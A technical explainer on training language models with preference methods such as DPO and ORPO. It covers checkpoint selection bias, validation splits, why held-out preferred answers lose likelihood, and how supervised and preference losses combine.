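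In one of Wang's examples, two training runs started from the same checkpoint, and one scored higher throughout on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Averaging helped because much of the noise came from variation in the models' answers. A validation loss on fixed answers has no such noise, so averaging can only smooth out the effects of the latest weight updates.

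### The best of many checkpoints

The more checkpoints a run saves, the more likely one of them is to score well by chance. If 16 checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score exceeds the true value by 1.77 standard errors on average, according to Hu and Tang (2026) in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. With four checkpoints, the excess is 1.03 standard errors.

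Checkpoints from one run share most of their errors, and shared errors don't affect which one is chosen, so the bias comes only from the errors that differ. If any two of the 16 checkpoints disagree on 8 of the 100 pairs, the unshared part of each checkpoint's error has a standard error of about 2 points, and the selected checkpoint looks about 3.5 points better than it is. Neighbouring checkpoints are more alike than distant ones, which lowers this bias. Trying four values of beta with 16 checkpoints each raises it, because the developers then choose among 64 candidates.

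Hu and Tang measured the bias in a different setting, where language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored best on a small, reused set. With 16 items in the set, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher. This is a more severe case than a single choice among checkpoints because selection took place over many rounds.

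Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied checkpoint selection in supervised rather than preference training. In 75 completed runs, they divided the test items into halves, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half and compared it with the final checkpoint on both. The selected checkpoint was 1.33 points better than the final one on the half used to choose it, but only 0.05 points better on the other half, with an interval of about −0.2 to 0.3. Nearly all of the apparent gain therefore came from scoring the checkpoint on the same items used to choose it.

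More validation data helped a little. In 60 mathematics runs, Chang and colleagues raised the number of validation examples from 32 to about 300. This improved the test accuracy of the chosen checkpoint by 0.32 points when they chose by the accuracy of generated answers. When they chose by the SFT loss, the improvement was 0.05 points, and its interval included zero. A larger validation set makes the measured loss less noisy, but it doesn't change how well the loss itself tracks accuracy.

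The simplest correction is to report the chosen checkpoint's results on untouched test pairs. In Hu and Tang's experiments, using 64 untouched items removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. If developers choose another checkpoint after seeing a disappointing test result, the test set has become a validation set.

When pairs are too scarce for this, the developers can split the validation set in half, choose on one half and score on the other, then swap the halves and average the two scores. This requires no further training. Choosing on 50 pairs is noisier than choosing on 100, so the average estimates the quality of a slightly worse choice than their final one, which uses all 100.

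Cross-validation uses the data more fully but takes more compute. With 500 pairs in five parts, the developers score each run on one part and use some of the remaining pairs to choose its checkpoint. Every pair is then scored by a model whose training and selection did not use it, and the accuracy interval narrows from ±9 points on 100 pairs to about ±4 on 500. The ±4 is approximate because the five training sets overlap. The result describes the whole procedure, including the selection rule, rather than any one of the five models. Plain cross-validation uses the same part to choose a checkpoint and to score it, so some selection bias remains.

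### Splits that create or hide a gap

None of these methods helps if the training and validation pairs are too closely related, for instance when a random split puts pairs with the same prompt in both sets. By Im and Li's relation, such training pairs change the held-out margins most. If two pairs with the same prompt favour the same kind of answer, memorizing the training pair also lowers the validation loss, which hides the gap between the two losses.

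The same fault can also create a gap. Suppose raters ranked three answers to a prompt, and the developers put "first beats second" in training and "second beats third" in validation. Training pushes the second answer down, which tends to shrink or reverse its margin over the third in validation.

The remedy is to split by prompt, so that all examples from the same prompt go into the same set. Chang and colleagues assigned examples by source question. Their 305 validation examples for one mathematics dataset came from 244 questions, so a split by example could have put variants of the same question in both training and validation. Near-duplicates need a further check, because two prompts may differ by a word and a model's answers to a prompt may be almost identical. Developers can search for long shared word sequences and keep each group of matches in the same set.

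The training and validation sets can also come from different sources. A dataset file often lists its sources one after another, so a developer who holds back the last tenth may be validating on a source that the training set lacks. Answers in *HelpSteer2*, a 2024 preference dataset from NVIDIA, average 1,493 characters, against 497 in its predecessor. A model trained on the older set and validated on the newer would be tested on answers three times as long as those it learned from. Because DPO sums log-likelihoods over tokens, longer answers allow larger margins and therefore larger losses on pairs the model ranks wrongly. In *HelpSteer2*, a standard index of annotator agreement on helpfulness also rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after the team clarified its guidelines and removed unreliable raters, so a split by date would have put the noisier labels on one side.

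Filtering only the training pairs has a similar effect. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, trained on the 10% of pairs in each dataset with the smallest margins under a separate DPO model, including pairs that this model ranked against the label. If developers filter this way but leave the validation set unfiltered, the training pairs are harder than the validation pairs, so the training loss can stay above the validation loss even when the model is memorizing.

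The DPO loss is 0.693 on every pair at the start of training, so it can't yet reveal differences between the training and validation sets. Developers can check for these differences before training by comparing the sets by answer length, source, annotator and log-likelihood under the reference model. If the sets differ, a new random split by prompt will show how much of the gap between training and validation loss came from the old split.

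### What the training curve leaves out

Some software averages the training loss over a whole epoch, a complete pass through the training pairs. If the loss falls steadily from 0.69 to 0.45 during an epoch, the plotted average is 0.57. A validation loss of 0.50 at the end of the epoch is then lower than the plotted training loss, although the model may already do better on the training pairs than on the validation pairs.

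Dropout can bias the comparison in the same direction. If it is active only in training, it usually raises the training loss, which can hide a gap between training and validation loss. Recomputing the loss on the training pairs with the saved checkpoint and dropout off corrects both problems.

A sudden drop in training loss at the start of each epoch often alarms developers. *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon* (2024), a study of such oscillations under Adam and other optimizers, cites threads from the Hugging Face and PyTorch forums in which users ask about it. The drop happens mainly because the model has already learned from every pair once when the second epoch begins. If the loss is 0.58 on new pairs and 0.50 on pairs seen once, the training curve falls from 0.58 to 0.50 within a few updates, while the validation curve doesn't move. With well-matched splits, the size of this first drop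 roughly measures the validation gap after one epoch.

One of the forum threads describes a loss that drops between epochs and then rises within them. Reshuffling the pairs each epoch may explain this. By the time the model reaches the first pairs of a new epoch, it has gone half an epoch on average without seeing them. For the final pairs, the average gap is one and a half epochs, so the model has had longer to forget them.

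### How long published runs lasted

Published work with small preference sets follows no common rule for the number of epochs. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on 7,221 pairs for seven epochs, or about 395 steps at 128 pairs per step. They evaluated a checkpoint every 25 steps, which gave 15 candidates, and also searched over learning rates and penalty strengths. Their validation measure for choosing checkpoints was MT-Bench, on which a GPT-4 model scored the generated answers. They trained their reward models for two epochs and chose checkpoints by the lowest validation loss.

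They also reported MT-Bench as a result, so selection may have inflated the DPO model's small gain on it, from 7.96 to 8.04. On their other benchmarks, the model's score rose for TruthfulQA and Arena Hard but fell for AlpacaEval.

In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) used DPO on 1,600 pairs to prepare models for experiments with newly collected preferences. They allowed up to five epochs and used held-out evaluation to choose how long to train. The checkpoints they kept had usually trained for one to three epochs.

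Epoch counts alone are a poor guide to which model fitted its pairs more closely. *HelpSteer2* used seven epochs and Singhal and colleagues used three, but with a learning rate 500 times as high and far smaller batches. At four pairs per update, one of their epochs has 400 updates, about as many as all seven in *HelpSteer2*. Developers who borrow a number of epochs also need the batch size, learning rate and beta that went with it.

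In more recent work, also on supervised training, Chang and colleagues tried fixing the length of each run in advance, at 249, 252 or 756 steps. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and used the final one as the baseline. With about 300 validation examples, checkpoints chosen by the accuracy of their generated answers scored higher than the final checkpoint by 0.01 points on average, with an interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.4. In these runs, a sensible fixed length did about as well as a search for the best checkpoint. That result may not carry over to DPO, where margins can keep growing as long as training continues.

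## Why held-out preferred answers become less likely

The preference loss on held-out pairs depends only on how much the likelihood of the preferred answer changes relative to that of the rejected one. Developers who log the likelihood of the preferred answers separately often see it fall on held-out pairs, which means the SFT loss on those pairs is rising. Supervised training alone can cause this, and DPO can cause it through a different mechanism, even while the preference loss on the same pairs is still improving.

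### Two ways supervised training raises the loss

SFT raises the probability of one wording for each training prompt. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so the combined probability of all other wordings must fall. Whether a held-out preferred answer becomes more or less likely depends largely on how closely it resembles the training answers.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) tracks this competition during training. It approximates the effect of one gradient step on the log-likelihood of another answer as a product of three factors. One is the distance between the model's current predictions and the training answer, which sets the strength of the step. Another is the similarity between the training example and the other answer, measured by the network's gradients. The third keeps the probabilities adding up to one. A step therefore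 makes answers similar to the training answer more likely and the rest less likely.

Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 examples from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated answers. Every 25 updates, they measured the likelihood of various answers to 500 of the training prompts. The training answers became more likely throughout. Paraphrases of those answers, which the model never saw, and preferred answers from the test set became slightly more likely at first, then less likely. Ren and Sutherland's explanation is that as the model gets close to the training answers, its updates shrink and do less to raise the likelihood of similar answers, so the downward push outweighs this effect. The test-set answers were paired with prompts they did not belong to, so this was not a true validation loss, but it improved and then worsened, as validation loss usually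 does.

Preferred answers to other training prompts, however, kept gaining likelihood, even when paired with a prompt they did not fit. This makes the model more likely to answer one question with text it learned for another, which Ren and Sutherland offer as an explanation for some hallucinations. The model is memorizing wordings, which takes probability away from good answers to the prompt.

The loss can also rise because the model concentrates on a few good answers. The table gives an invented case in which a prompt has ten equally good answers, and the held-out preferred answer is equally likely to be any of them.

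| Model | Probability of the ten good answers | Chance of writing a good answer | Expected held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 5% each | 50% | 3.00 |
| Concentrates on two good answers | 40% for each of two, 1% for each of eight | 88% | 3.87 |
| Repeats an unsuitable training answer | 3% each | 30% | 3.51 |

Both fine-tuned models have a higher loss than the original. The one that writes the best answers has the highest loss, because eight times out of ten the held-out answer is one that it rarely writes. The developers can't tell from the loss curve alone which of the two models they have.

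Memorization can also leave the validation loss unchanged if the validation examples share the wording the model memorized. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 3,981 moves from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The four moves were named up, down, left and right in every prompt. The models did well on new puzzles with the same instructions. When the moves were named 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead, success rose briefly and then fell to near zero as training continued.

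The models could still solve the puzzles. When Lin and colleagues gave them the numbered instructions but scored their answers by the old words, success closely tracked the rate on ordinary puzzles. The models had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed. Naming the moves with random words during training markedly improved success on new instructions and reduced it only slightly on the old ones. Lin and colleagues measured task success rather than loss, but a random validation split of their original data would have contained only the old wording, so it would not have revealed the problem.

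### SFT loss as a guide to answer quality

The best-known evidence that answers can improve while SFT validation loss rises comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Validation loss rose after the first epoch, but further epochs improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings of the answers. The researchers chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score on validation prompts.

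Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) saw something similar in *LIMA* when they trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model for 15 epochs on only 1,000 carefully selected examples. During training, ChatGPT's ratings of the model's generated answers improved, but so did perplexity on held-out answers rise (perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token). They therefore used 50 held-out examples to pick a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs. They measured perplexity on answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, so part of the rise may reflect a change of style.

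Neither paper establishes why the two measures diverged. A model that concentrated its probability on a few good answers would produce this pattern, and so would one that grew overconfident about individual tokens. If a token's probability falls from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, the summed loss rises by 3.9, even though the model would rarely write that token at either probability.

In the mathematics runs of Chang and colleagues, extra validation data barely improved the checkpoints chosen by SFT loss, which also suggests that this loss is a weak guide to the best checkpoint. A rise in SFT validation loss after the first epoch is therefore poor evidence that the answers have become worse, and no evidence that they have improved. Both InstructGPT and LIMA relied on judgements of generated answers to decide whether the answers had improved.

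### How the DPO loss improves while both answers lose likelihood

Preference training adds a cause that does not exist in SFT. Suppose that during DPO a preferred answer loses 5 nats (units of natural-log likelihood) and the rejected answer loses 25. With beta at 0.1, the margin and the loss are

$$m = 0.1\,\big[(-5) - (-25)\big] = 2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.127$$

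The preference loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.127, and the pair counts as correct. But the preferred answer is now about 150 times less likely than under the reference model. Its SFT loss has risen by 5 when summed over tokens, or by 0.05 per token if the answer has 100 tokens. The DPO loss would be the same if the preferred answer had gained 20 nats of log-probability and the rejected one had not changed, or if the preferred answer had lost 80 nats and the rejected one 100.

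In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-likelihood of preferred answers in the training pairs while the preference loss improves. Developers can check for the same pattern on held-out pairs.

Part of the explanation is a matter of probability theory. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports an argument from earlier work that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of preferred answers, because their expected gain is the negative of a KL divergence. For answers sampled from the reference model, the average gain is indeed

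$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

This is the opposite direction of KL divergence from the one in the RLHF objective. If both answers in every held-out pair come from the reference model, the identity applies to the two groups taken together, whatever the labels. Let $K$ be the average divergence over prompts, $G_w$ the average gain of the preferred answers and $M$ the average margin. Then

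$$G_w = \frac{M}{2\beta} - K$$

In the example above, $M/(2\beta)$ is 10. If the averages over the whole set matched that pair, $K$ would be 15 and the average log-probability of the preferred answers would fall by 5 nats. With the same margin and a $K$ of 6, it would rise by 4. Taken alone, then, the preferred answers become less likely on average when $K$, the divergence from the reference model, exceeds $M/(2\beta)$.

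The identity doesn't hold for training pairs, because the weights depend on those answers. A model can memorize them and raise their likelihood. Preferred answers may therefore become more likely on training pairs and less likely on held-out ones, which creates a gap between training and validation loss in the SFT term.

When the answers come from other sources, the identity no longer applies exactly. But if developers have fine-tuned the reference model on preferred answers, it roughly reproduces their distribution, and new preferred answers should lose likelihood as the trained model moves away from it. Ren and Sutherland confirmed an earlier finding that longer SFT before DPO worsens the fall in likelihood for both preferred and rejected answers. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), the likelihood of preferred programs rose steadily during SFT, then fell during the DPO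 that followed.

### Why similar answers make the fall worse

To find out what drives displacement, Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to one training prompt with single-token answers. The prompts came from a dataset of statements that a model agrees or disagrees with. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts.

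The preferred token lost at least 21 percentage points of probability in every reported setting. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were variants such as lowercase "yes". Displacement therefore requires neither long answers nor conflicts between examples. It also occurred without the SFT phase and with IPO instead of DPO.

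Their explanation starts from the network's last layer. The model represents the text so far as a vector, called the hidden embedding, and has another vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden embedding, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which raises the score of any token whose vector points in that direction.

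A simplified one-dimensional example shows how "Yes" can become more likely. Let each token's vector be a single number for how affirmative it is: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". The difference between "No" and "Never" is +0.5, so the training step makes the hidden embedding more affirmative. If the embedding moves by 0.5, the score of "Yes" rises by 0.5, while "No" falls by 0.5 and "Never" by 0.75. The preference loss improves because the score of "No" rises relative to "Never", even though it falls relative to "Yes". Training also changes the token vectors, which this example leaves out. Razin and colleagues' theorem accounts for those changes, and under it the preferred token's probability still falls faster when the two token vectors are more closely aligned.

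For longer answers, they derived a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred answer and $S_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \lVert S_w \rVert^2$$

If the two sums are identical, the score is zero. If $S_l$ points in the same direction as $S_w$, the score is $\lVert S_w \rVert^2$ when $S_l$ has twice the magnitude and $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert S_w \rVert^2$ when it has half. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's likelihood. Almost all inner products between hidden embeddings in current models are positive, so each extra token in the rejected answer tends to raise the score. In pairs with high scores, the rejected answer was often longer than the preferred one.

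The theory treats hidden embeddings as freely adjustable, which they are not in a real network. Razin and colleagues therefore tested the score by training three models on subsets of 512 pairs, each chosen to represent one of five score levels. On UltraFeedback, higher-scoring subsets had larger falls in the likelihood of preferred answers in every model, while preferred answers in the lowest-scoring subsets became more likely. The edit distance between the two answers, which had earlier been suggested as a predictor, did not predict the falls. The score is practical for a small project because computing it takes only one pass over the data before training. However, the researchers measured the falls on the same pairs they had used for training.

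### How pushing down one answer strengthens another

Ren and Sutherland describe a different mechanism, the squeezing effect, which comes from the softmax function. A gradient step that pushes down one token lowers that token's score and raises the score of each other token in proportion to its current probability. The most probable of these therefore gets the largest increase. The table shows the calculation for four tokens and a step size of 1.

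| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.6% | 59.6% |
| B | 20% | 14.0% | 28.1% |
| C | 8% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| D | 2% | 0.4% | 2.3% |

Token D had a probability of only 2%. Pushing it down also lowers the combined probability of B and C by 9 percentage points, even though the update doesn't target them, and raises A's probability by more than 10 points. If the good answers continue with B, they become less likely. Pushing down A, the most probable token, instead spreads its probability over the others.

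The table shows only the downward push, but DPO also pushes the preferred answer up. At the token where the two answers first differ, both pushes act on the same context, and their effects on the scores of all the other tokens cancel. After that the contexts differ, so nothing directly offsets the push against the rejected answer's later tokens. Its effect on the preferred answer depends on how similarly the network represents the two contexts. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in full sequences with pushes in both directions.

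Ren and Sutherland's experiments are consistent with this explanation. During DPO, every kind of answer they tracked became less likely, including preferred answers and their paraphrases. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most probable token at each position in the preferred answers, given the words before it. Over eight epochs, the log-likelihood of these tokens rose from −113 to −63, faster than the log-likelihood of the preferred answers had risen during SFT (from −130 to −90). These tokens reflect what the model already tended to write, whether or not raters liked it, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that making them more likely encourages repeated phrases.

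Squeezing is strongest when the rejected answer was already improbable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that also process images, attributes the problem to rejected answers that the model already scores as bad. Pairs containing these answers have a small loss, but the gradient from the rejected answer can remain disproportionately large and noisy.

### Pairs written by other models

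Preference pairs written by another model or a person are called off-policy, and pairs sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy. The rejected answer in an off-policy pair is usually improbable under the model being trained. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects the fall in likelihood.

Their analysis compares the derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

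$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi_l} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}$$

As the rejected answer becomes less likely, the ratio grows without limit. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops controlling the likelihood of the preferred answer and only lowers that of the rejected one. Because the two answers share many tokens and patterns, the preferred answer then becomes less likely too, and the lost probability spreads to answers outside the dataset.

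The ratio overstates the imbalance, because the DPO loss has derivatives of equal size and opposite sign with respect to the two answers' log-likelihoods. The softmax still introduces a bounded imbalance. For a preferred token with a probability of 0.9, the loss pushes the score up by only 0.1 times the size of that derivative, while for a rejected token with a probability of 0.01, it pushes the score down by 0.99 times that size. If the model has already learned the preferred answers through SFT, the loss therefore has little room to improve them but can still push hard against unlikely rejected ones.

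Yan and colleagues first illustrated the process in a tiny network with four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the training pairs. The preferred answers rose in probability and later declined, and some of the probability they lost went to the two unseen answers. This took hundreds of epochs, and they intended the model to exaggerate effects that are milder in practice. The decline was weakest when all the answers in the pairs were fairly probable at the start.

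They then trained two Baichuan2 models with DPO on mathematics problems. The 5,826 on-policy pairs came from the models' own solutions, with GPT-4 selecting the best and worst of eight. The off-policy pairs used the dataset's official solutions as preferred answers and a Qwen model's solutions as rejected answers. The table shows the share of test solutions that received full marks from GPT-4.

| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | 13B model | 33B model |
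|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Own model | Own model | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Official solutions | Own model | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Own model | Qwen | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Official solutions | Qwen | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The 13B results fit the theory. Training on the model's own answers helped, training against Qwen's answers hurt, and the likelihood of rejected answers fell most slowly when both answers were on-policy. The 33B results are much less clear, since fully off-policy pairs came second and no setting did noticeably worse than the untrained model. With about 2,000 test problems, a score near 45 percent has a standard error of about one percentage point, so some of the 33B differences may be due to chance.

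A developer with a few hundred purchased or downloaded pairs is usually training on off-policy data. The developer can therefore expect the likelihood of preferred answers to fall, by an amount that depends partly on where the pairs came from.

### Cases in which the fall did harm

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. They infer that displacement is often benign in training on general instructions, because DPO has improved many models in that setting. They also found a case in safety training where displacement was not benign.

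In one experiment, researchers used DPO to try to make two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more of the unsafe prompts in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. For each prompt, the model wrote two answers. A judge model marked refusals as preferable to compliance, and a reward model broke ties. The preference loss fell during training, but the refusal rate on the training prompts also fell, from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for the Llama model and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for the Gemma model. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

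The models already refused often, so both answers were refusals for over 70 percent of the prompts. Training one refusal against another resembles training "No" against "Never". It made both refusals less likely and compliant answers more likely. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead. Adding an SFT term also prevented the refusal rate from falling, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

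The models became worse on both training and test prompts, so this failure is not overfitting in the sense of learning features that hold only for the training pairs. A developer who looked for a gap between the two sets would have seen little sign of a problem.

Ren and Sutherland's evidence of harm is less direct. They ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers would no longer be improbable and the squeezing effect would weaken. Other answers then lost likelihood more slowly during DPO. Before DPO, ChatGPT and Claude, acting as judges, both slightly favoured the standard model over the model with extra SFT. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the answers of the model with extra SFT 69 percent of the time, and Claude 60 percent. By the sixth epoch, these rates had fallen to 67 and 54 percent. The extra SFT changes more than the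 squeezing effect, so the comparison doesn't prove that squeezing caused the difference.

Pushing down rejected answers may also be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's gradient into a part that makes preferred answers more likely and a part that makes rejected ones less likely. Its experiments suggest that the second part has little effect on the kinds of examples in the training data but shapes behaviour on unfamiliar ones later in training, and may contribute to DPO's advantage over SFT in generalization. Protecting the preferred answers by no longer pushing down rejected ones could therefore weaken generalization.

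### When a slightly lower likelihood goes with better answers

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) make the broadest comparison of likelihood and answer quality. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, for a single epoch with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which stops penalizing a pair once the preferred answer leads by a set amount. For each loss, they tried six settings of its main constant. They measured the average log-likelihood per token of preferred answers on held-out validation pairs.

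To measure quality, they generated answers to 433 separate prompts and compared them with answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models. A reward model scored both answers in each pair, and the logistic function turned the difference in scores into a win probability. The result is a graded version of the win rate, judged by the reward model instead of a human.

Win probability did not reliably rise with the likelihood of preferred answers. The relation was curved, and a quadratic fit had about 25 percent less error than a straight line for both models. The best checkpoints usually had likelihoods in the middle of the range, rather than the highest likelihood for preferred answers and the lowest for rejected ones. For DPO and IPO, win probability fell after about 1,000 steps when the difference between the two likelihoods was very large. Answer length didn't explain the pattern, since it showed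 no significant correlation with likelihood.

Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit of a slightly lower likelihood to diversity. Within each training method, models that assigned preferred answers a lower likelihood produced more varied word sequences across their outputs. Early in training, this variety and the win probability rose together. But on two sets of trivia-style questions, which test factual recall, models that assigned preferred answers a higher likelihood scored better. A falling likelihood is therefore more of a concern for a product that answers factual questions than for one that drafts stories.

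The diversity explanation is plausible but not established. Each data point is a checkpoint, and likelihood, diversity and how well the model has learned the preferences all change together during training. If win probability rises while likelihood falls, the model may simply be learning what raters like, with the fall in likelihood as a side effect. The results do show that, for these models, a lower held-out likelihood doesn't necessarily mean worse answers.

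### Two warning signs in the token probabilities

A moderate fall in likelihood may be harmless, so Shi and colleagues looked for signs that it had gone too far. Both of their indicators use the ten most probable tokens at each generation step, so neither requires a judge.

The first sign is a fall in the entropy of those ten tokens after an initial rise. Entropy is highest when the tokens are equally probable. Suppose only two tokens are likely at some position, and the preferred answer's token starts at 80 percent and the alternative at 20. The entropy is 0.72 bits. As the preferred token declines, the entropy rises to 1 bit at 50–50, then returns to 0.72 at 20–80. The entropy therefore rises while the probability is becoming more evenly spread and falls once the alternative has become the more likely token. In the DPO and IPO runs, the entropy often began to fall at about the same time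 as the win probability.

The timing differs from what the squeezing effect would suggest, because if probability flowed to the model's most likely tokens from the start, entropy would fall from the start too. Ren and Sutherland trained much smaller models for up to eight epochs, whereas Shi and colleagues trained for one. Ren and Sutherland also took their measurements on the text of the preferred answers rather than on freely generated text. The two sets of results may describe different stages of the process.

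The other sign is that the total probability of the top ten tokens falls. This happened in the hinge-loss runs, where entropy kept rising even as quality declined. A 200-token answer sampled without restrictions contains about 4 tokens from outside the top ten if those ten hold 98 percent of the probability on average, and about 20 if they hold 90 percent. With 20, the text can become incoherent or switch languages mid-sentence.

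Shi and colleagues propose stopping a run when entropy drops below a threshold, but they don't give a threshold that would suit other models. Their evidence comes from two sizes of one company's model, a closed reward model and a private set of prompts. Entropy also depends on the task, because a question with one correct answer should produce low entropy. Developers who try the indicators therefore need to measure them on the same prompts throughout the run, starting with the reference model.

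## What happens when the supervised and preference losses are added

DPO can make preferred answers less likely even as its own loss falls. The usual remedy is to add the SFT loss on those answers, which falls only when they become more likely. The weight developers choose for the SFT loss affects both what the model learns and how the plotted total loss should be interpreted.

### Forms of the combined loss

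The simplest combined loss uses DPO as the preference part, so the total is the DPO loss plus α times the SFT loss.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) traces this loss to three 2024 works: *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* by Pang, Yuan and colleagues, the Nemotron-4 340B technical report, and a theoretical paper by Liu, Lu and colleagues. It gives a β of 0.1 and an α of 1 as common settings.

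An α of 1 can mean very different things, because some implementations sum the SFT loss over tokens and others average it. For a preferred answer of $T$ tokens, the two versions of the SFT term are

$$-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\frac{\alpha}{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The DPO term uses summed log-likelihoods whether the supervised term is summed or averaged over tokens. On a 200-token answer, an averaged supervised term with a weight α of 1 therefore has the same effect as a summed one with an α of 0.005. Developers who copy a weight from a paper also need to know whether its code sums or averages. *Rethinking DPO* uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer in its formula, so its term is summed.

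Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) puts the weight on the preference part instead. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, start from the average log-likelihood per token and turn it back into a probability:

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big), \qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, so $P_\theta$ is a typical token probability (the geometric mean) and not the probability of the whole answer. The loss is

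$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The supervised and preference terms both average over tokens. Hong and colleagues set λ to 0.25 for Phi-2, 0.2 for Llama-2 7B and 0.1 for Mistral 7B. Dividing the whole loss by λ gives equivalent α values of 4, 5 and 10. ORPO has no reference model and no separate SFT stage. One epoch of ORPO on UltraFeedback with Mistral 7B took 5.5 hours, compared with 12.6 for DPO.

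ORPO has no reference model, so its preference loss, the odds-ratio loss, doesn't start at 0.693. Suppose the average log-likelihood per token is −1.0 for the preferred answer and −1.1 for the rejected one. The odds are then 0.58 and 0.50, the odds-ratio loss is 0.62, and the SFT loss is 1.00. With the odds-ratio loss weighted by λ = 0.1, the total is 1.06, and the odds-ratio loss contributes only 0.06 of it. If the odds-ratio loss fell from 0.62 to 0.40, a rise of about 2 percent in the SFT loss would cancel the improvement in the total. An ORPO loss curve at this setting is therefore almost entirely an SFT curve, and a rise in held-out loss is little evidence about how well the model predicts preferences.

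The preference loss is still necessary, because SFT alone doesn't teach a model to avoid rejected answers. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter OPT model on only the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, and the rejected answers became more likely too. When they added the odds-ratio term with a λ of 1, the likelihood of the preferred answers changed in much the same way as before, but the rejected answers became less likely. SFT loss can therefore fall while the model gets no better at telling good answers from bad ones.

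ORPO did well in the paper's tests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 model to judge a model's answers against GPT-4's, Phi-2 won 6.35 percent of comparisons after ORPO and 0.78 percent after SFT followed by DPO. The DPO baselines may have been weak, since the same recipe on Llama-2 produced outputs that the researchers could not evaluate. On HH-RLHF, with a reward model as judge, ORPO beat DPO in 71 percent of cases for a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model but only 42 percent for a 125-million-parameter one.

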